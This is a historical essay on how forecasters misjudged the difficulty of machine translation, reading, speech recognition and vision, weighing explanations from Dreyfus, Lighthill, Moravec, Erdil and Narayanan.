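Most of the early forecasters who gave dates for translation, print readers or vision, from Dostert in 1954 to Minsky and Papert in 1973, expected success too soon. Recent forecasters have more often expected progress on language and image tests to come later than it did, although Planned Obsolescence notes that the experts of 2016 expected progress in games and robotics too soon. The contrast depends partly on which early forecasters are counted, since Bar-Hillel and Pierce underestimated machines.

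Recent targets are also more precise. A question about OSWorld specifies the tasks, the scoring and the date, much as ARPA's 1971 speech target did. The AI Impacts milestones are less exact because they set a human standard but no test, though they are far clearer than the RAND panel's "automated language translators". Precision makes a forecast easier to score but doesn't make the target more useful. Harpy met ARPA's target but could not take dictation, and a program can do well on OSWorld but fail at an unfamiliar office job.

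The most accurate recent forecasts looked only about a year ahead. Long horizons can't explain all the early failures, though, because many of those forecasts were short-range too. Reifler expected the page reader within two years, Dostert expected machine translation within three to five, and Minsky and Papert expected the circuit-board robot within three. Unlike these men, the recent forecasters had a system that already did part of the job on a fixed test, and a series of earlier scores to extend. Some early forecasters worked under similar conditions and did well. Samuel was right about ARPA's speech target a year ahead, and IBM delivered its Tangora recogniser when it said it would. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that experts have become better judges of difficulty.

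A record of one-year forecasts on a new benchmark is even weaker evidence about twenty-year forecasts. If a forecaster overestimates a quantity's growth by 10% in one year, the forecast is only 10% too high. If the same error recurs every year for twenty years, the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. If the yearly errors are equally large but vary at random in direction, they mostly cancel, and the forecast is typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. The record is usually too short to distinguish these cases. Prieto found that accuracy did not decline with the length of the forecast, but he compared horizons of less than a year with horizons of about two years.

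Benchmarks also rarely stay useful long enough for distant forecasts. The best OSWorld score nearly tripled in about a year, so asking what it will be in 2045 would be pointless. A twenty-year forecast has to be about the task itself, which again raises the disputes over what counts as translating or transcribing well.

A one-year forecast can be accurate even if the forecaster doesn't know which methods will matter later. In 1976, somebody who knew Harpy well could probably have predicted its score for 1977, but that would not have helped them foresee that programs trained on recordings would take free dictation twenty years later. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. The 2016 respondents who estimated chances gave figures for twenty years ahead, which can be checked in 2036.

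## Why the difficulty was misjudged: the explanations tested

Forecasters who don't know which method will work can still ask what makes a task hard. Critics offered answers by 1960, soon after the first deadlines had passed. Most of these answers imply something about the order in which reading, translation, dictation and scene understanding should have arrived, so we can compare them with the actual order.

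### Dreyfus on trees and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the best-known early criticism of artificial intelligence, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), for the RAND Corporation. He found that researchers in game playing, problem solving and translation had early success with simple tasks, or with poor work on complex ones, and then progress slowed. Two researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

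The 1954 translation demonstration fits his comparison well, since many of its dictionary codes worked only for the chosen sentences. But some successes on simplified tasks did lead to success on harder ones. Yann LeCun's network read postcode digits in 1989, a later version read cheques, and a much larger network of the same kind named objects in photographs in 2012.

These methods differed in how much they relied on the simplification. Audrey's would have become less reliable with each added word, while LeCun's could improve with more examples. Researchers can partly test for this reliance in advance by making the task slightly harder and measuring how much performance drops. Hearsay-II did much worse when its builders widened its grammar only moderately, a sign that free dictation was still far off.

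Dreyfus's second argument was about context. "Stand near me" can mean pressing close when said to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. Dreyfus thought people respond to such cues without listing them, and settle a meaning only as precisely as they need to. A program needs exact data, and since the meaning of each word depends on the others, he argued, it would have to settle the meanings of all the other words before it could settle the meaning of any one.

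He used this argument to sort tasks by whether a computer could do them. He thought a program could read a typed page or look up words in a dictionary. He listed no suitable kind of program for translating natural language or for recognising varied or distorted patterns. He was right that clean print would come first, but digital computers now do the other tasks too.

A program can get around the circle he described by keeping several meanings for each word, scoring them in combination and choosing the set that fits best. David Waltz's program did something similar with line drawings in 1972, and Harpy did it with sounds and words in 1976.

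Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's criticism largely correct, and impressive in hindsight. He points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the explicit rules of the time. That reading makes the argument much stronger, since nobody has written rules that capture context well enough for good translation. But Dreyfus also wrote that significant progress on the hard tasks had to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort". He thought a digital computer could simulate a brain in principle but not in practice. He gave little attention to programs that learn from examples, although he acknowledged the relative success of Uhr and Vossler's program, which generated its own features.

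In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. This is a fair objection to Dreyfus's strongest conclusions, but Dreyfus's doubts were a better guide to the next ten years than Papert's own plan for the summer of 1966.

In later work Dreyfus put more weight on the fact that computers have no bodies. Translation and dictation programs are strong evidence that those tasks don't require a body, but they provide less evidence about whether a machine needs one to learn to reach for a cup.

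### Lighthill and the explosion of combinations

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of the field, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In his report *Artificial Intelligence*, published in 1973, Lighthill (1972) singled out one general cause of the disappointments, the "combinatorial explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items grows far faster. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used the report as the basis for its decision to end support for artificial intelligence research in all but two universities.

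If each word in a sentence has five possible meanings, a ten-word sentence has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations of meanings, and a twenty-word sentence has about 95 trillion. If a program tries them all, a computer a million times as fast can handle sentences only eight words longer in the same time.

Lighthill concluded that programs succeed in narrow fields, where their builders can supply detailed knowledge. The table compares his verdicts with what followed.

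| Task | Lighthill's verdict in 1972 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Print | Good progress, but surprisingly difficult | A machine read ordinary type aloud in 1976 |
| Handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Programs read postcode digits in 1989 and cheques in 1996 |
| Speech | Only very small vocabularies | Harpy handled 1,011 words in 1976, with a restricted grammar |
| Translation | Poor prospects for a versatile commercial system | Free rough translation reached the web in 1997 |
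| Scenes | Slow even for everyday objects of very different shapes | Programs named objects in photographs from 2012 |

He was too pessimistic about handwriting and speech. He thought a program could learn to recognise words from more and more speakers only if the vocabulary was about as small as the ten digits. In 1992 researchers at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which recognised several thousand words from any speaker of English after training on recordings of thousands of volunteers. But he also reported a general view that nobody would build a broad learning system with a large store of knowledge before 2000, and that forecast was right, as the successful programs of the 1990s each did one job.

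Speech researchers avoided the explosion by discarding most combinations early. Suppose, in the example above, that the fit of each meaning depends only on the meaning chosen for the previous word. For each new word, the program then needs to keep only the best path to each of its five meanings, because a worse path to the same meaning can never end up better. That takes 5 × 5 = 25 calculations for each word after the first, or 475 for a twenty-word sentence instead of 95 trillion.

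This shortcut made hidden Markov models practical, but it ignores links between distant words. A translation program that used a similar shortcut could therefore write that someone ate a good lawyer. Lighthill identified a real obstacle but underestimated how useful an approximate answer could be.

### Children's skills and experts' skills

In *Why can't machines do things that babies can?* (Web of Stories, recorded in 2011), Minsky said that artificial intelligence had begun with advanced problems that people wrongly considered hard. By 1961 computers could solve mathematical problems that only very advanced students could manage. Fifty years later, he knew of no program that really understood why you can pull something with a string but not push it.

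"Moravec's paradox" is the observation that expert reasoning is easy for machines and a small child's skills are hard. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, offered an explanation in his book *Mind Children* (1988), which AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes. He thought that perception and movement rely on a billion years of evolution, and that people do them well without noticing the work involved. Abstract thought, he wrote, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems difficult only because people have not yet mastered it.

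This explains the misjudgement of vision well. Papert expected a machine to name a cup only weeks after it could name a brick, and people who recognise both at a glance have little reason to expect one to be much harder than the other. Samuel gave much the same explanation when he described how people make sense of a group photograph.

Moravec's paradox fits the order of the four tasks less well. Nearly every child learns to understand speech and recognise the things in a room, while reading takes years of school and professional translation takes special training. If the paradox held, machines should have mastered reading and translation first. Reading print did come first, but translation as good as an average translator's came last, in about 2024 or 2025. Translation took longer partly because Bar-Hillel compared machines with professionals.

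Translation probably relies on old, unconscious knowledge of boxes, pens and people. One could defend the paradox on those grounds, but this makes it less useful for forecasting. If an expert skill can depend on knowledge that a child has, we can't say whether the skill is hard for machines until we know how much it depends on that knowledge.

### Moravec's arithmetic

In 1998, Moravec also tried to calculate how much computing power perception needs, measuring it in MIPS, or millions of instructions a second.

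1. The retina at the back of the eye reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such report.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

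The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by volume, is the weakest. Moravec put the brain at about 100 billion nerve cells and the retina at 100 million, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by cells instead of volume gives 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. Both methods assume that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina.

The table sets his estimates beside some machines and programs.

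| Machine or job | MIPS |
|---|---|
| Typical computer for artificial intelligence research, 1960 to 1990 | About 1 |
| Computers when good programs for reading print appeared, late 1980s | 10 |
| Harpy, to keep pace with a speaker | 28 |
| Sphinx II, 1992 | About 115 |
| Finding solid objects in clutter (Moravec's estimate) | 10,000 |
| Matching the whole brain (Moravec's estimate) | 100 million |

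In 1966 a laboratory computer ran at somewhat less than one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Computing became much cheaper over the next 25 years, but research groups mostly bought more and cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Moravec concluded that the field had barely advanced for most of its history.

More computing power alone would not have made the 1966 summer project succeed, because a program that analyzes a single photograph can run slowly, unlike one that has to keep up with a moving camera. Moravec knew of programs that could find objects in clutter in about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 1 MIPS they would take ten hours, so the MIT group could have run such a program overnight if anyone had known how to write it. The simple edge-finding programs of the time couldn't even handle three white cubes.

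Faster computers would still have helped indirectly. Cutting the wait for a result from ten hours to a few seconds lets a researcher try hundreds of ideas a day instead of one. But Moravec's figures overstate the link between computing power and success. He dated good programs for reading print to the 10-MIPS computers of the late 1980s, but Kurzweil's machine had read ordinary type in many fonts more than ten years earlier.

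Moravec put the brain's power at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and expected $1,000 computers to match it in the 2020s. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, similar to one H100, an AI processor. Moravec's figure is at the bottom of that range, so his hardware forecast was roughly right for data centres, though an H100 costs far more than $1,000. But the models of 2026 still often misjudge distances in a furnished room, so this much computing power isn't enough by itself.

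### The missing examples

Brown and colleagues argued in 1990 that weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text had held back statistical translation. The same explanation applies to much of the forecasting record. Early forecasters mostly expected people to write the rules, so they asked how long that would take, and few considered when a million labelled photographs would be available.

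If the early attempts failed for lack of examples, each task should have become feasible once somebody had collected enough of them and had a computer that could use them. Scene understanding, speech recognition and good translation fit this explanation. Nobody in 1966 had anything like the ImageNet contest's labelled photographs or IBM's collection of translated sentences.

Examples alone would have been nearly useless to a laboratory in 1966, which would also have needed the computing and a suitable training method. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 trained for about six days on two graphics processors, each capable of roughly a trillion operations a second. A 1-MIPS computer would have needed more than ten thousand years. AI as Normal Technology dates most of the scientific ideas behind training networks with several layers to the 1980s. It attributes the delay after that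 to the lack of graphics processors, but large collections of labelled photographs were also new.

The explanation fits print less well. The programs that read most printed text in the late 1980s relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters and learned very little. Free web translation also began with hand-written rules. Rules were enough when letter shapes varied little or when readers accepted a rough translation.

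How many examples are enough also depends on the learning method. Erdil points out that current systems train on far more data than a person ever receives, and infers that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks. A better method might therefore have succeeded earlier with fewer examples.

Some forecasters went on assuming that programmers would have to write a machine's rules well after the 1960s. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes a 2013 forecast by Frey and Osborne, which assumed that automating a job would depend on programmers planning for every contingency. The year before, a neural network that had learned to name objects from examples had won the ImageNet contest.

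### Moravec's paradox as a guide to what comes next

Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who wrote the AI as Normal Technology essay in 2026, argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them and ignore those that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

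This selection alone can create the pattern. Suppose equal numbers of tasks are easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. A task's difficulty for people is then unrelated to its difficulty for machines. But if researchers leave out the first two groups, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other. An earlier forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, similarly concluded that human and machine difficulty are poorly aligned, not opposite.

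Narayanan's historical objection is that people cited computer vision as a standard example of the paradox until the breakthrough of 2012. Someone who relied on the paradox in 2011 would have had no warning of that breakthrough. A defender could answer that the paradox concerns the order of achievements, and that machines beat the world chess champion 15 years before they became good at naming objects. But that claim is much weaker than a prediction of which task machines will master next.

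Erdil had already defended a narrower version in December 2024. He agrees that age alone does not make a skill hard for machines, since communication is old and computers exchange data much faster than people do. He expects a skill to be hard for machines if it is old and was also very valuable for survival and reproduction. He also revises Moravec's explanation. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the brain's connections might hold 100,000 gigabytes, so genes could not have passed on a billion years of detailed experience. He thinks evolution instead improved the brain's design and how it learns.

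Erdil suggests predicting which skills machines will master first by looking at how far the best people surpass ordinary ones. The gap is wide in mathematics and narrow in basic movement, so he expects machines to take over much of mathematics and programming before plumbing or surgery. Gymnastics seems to be an exception because its gap is wide, but it is not an old skill in evolutionary terms, as running is. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and walking the distance takes about nine. The gap in chess is larger, since a random person given four and a half times as long to think would still lose to a champion.

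The four tasks provide little evidence that differences in human skill predict how hard a task is for machines. People differ far more in how well they translate than in how well they recognise a cup, yet machines could name a cup long before they reached Bar-Hillel's standard in translation. Erdil reasonably treats the measure as one signal among several.

Narayanan prefers to ask whether a task is closed, with fixed rules and a limited range of cases, or open. This distinction fits the history of each task well. Machines read special fonts before handwriting, recognized ten spoken digits before they took dictation, translated weather forecasts before general text, and interpreted scenes of blocks before rooms. But the distinction doesn't help much in comparing one open task with another, and it doesn't predict when machines will succeed at a task.

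### How optimists and pessimists went wrong

The optimists usually extrapolated from a demonstration. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of seeing a simple system work and assuming that a useful thinking machine will grow out of it. Dostert extrapolated from a machine translation of about sixty sentences, and Minsky and Papert from programs that dealt with scenes of blocks.

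The pessimists started from a real difficulty and then assumed that only one route led past it, or that none did.

| Critic | Real difficulty | Mistaken assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Choosing a word's meaning can take knowledge of the world | People would have to write that knowledge down |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | People use context that nobody can reduce to rules | Digital computers could not use it either |
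| Pierce, 1969 | Listeners fill in much of what they hear | General dictation needs a native speaker's knowledge |
| Lighthill, 1972 | Combinations multiply rapidly | Approximate methods would not cope with large vocabularies |

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described similar difficulties without making either mistake. In remarks that Muehlhauser reprints, he suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. Two years later he wrote that first-rate translation would require some primitive notion of meaning, and that this might take "some time and significant innovation". No new type of computer was needed, because ordinary digital machines can run neural networks. But most of the weights in those networks have no easily described job, much as he imagined.
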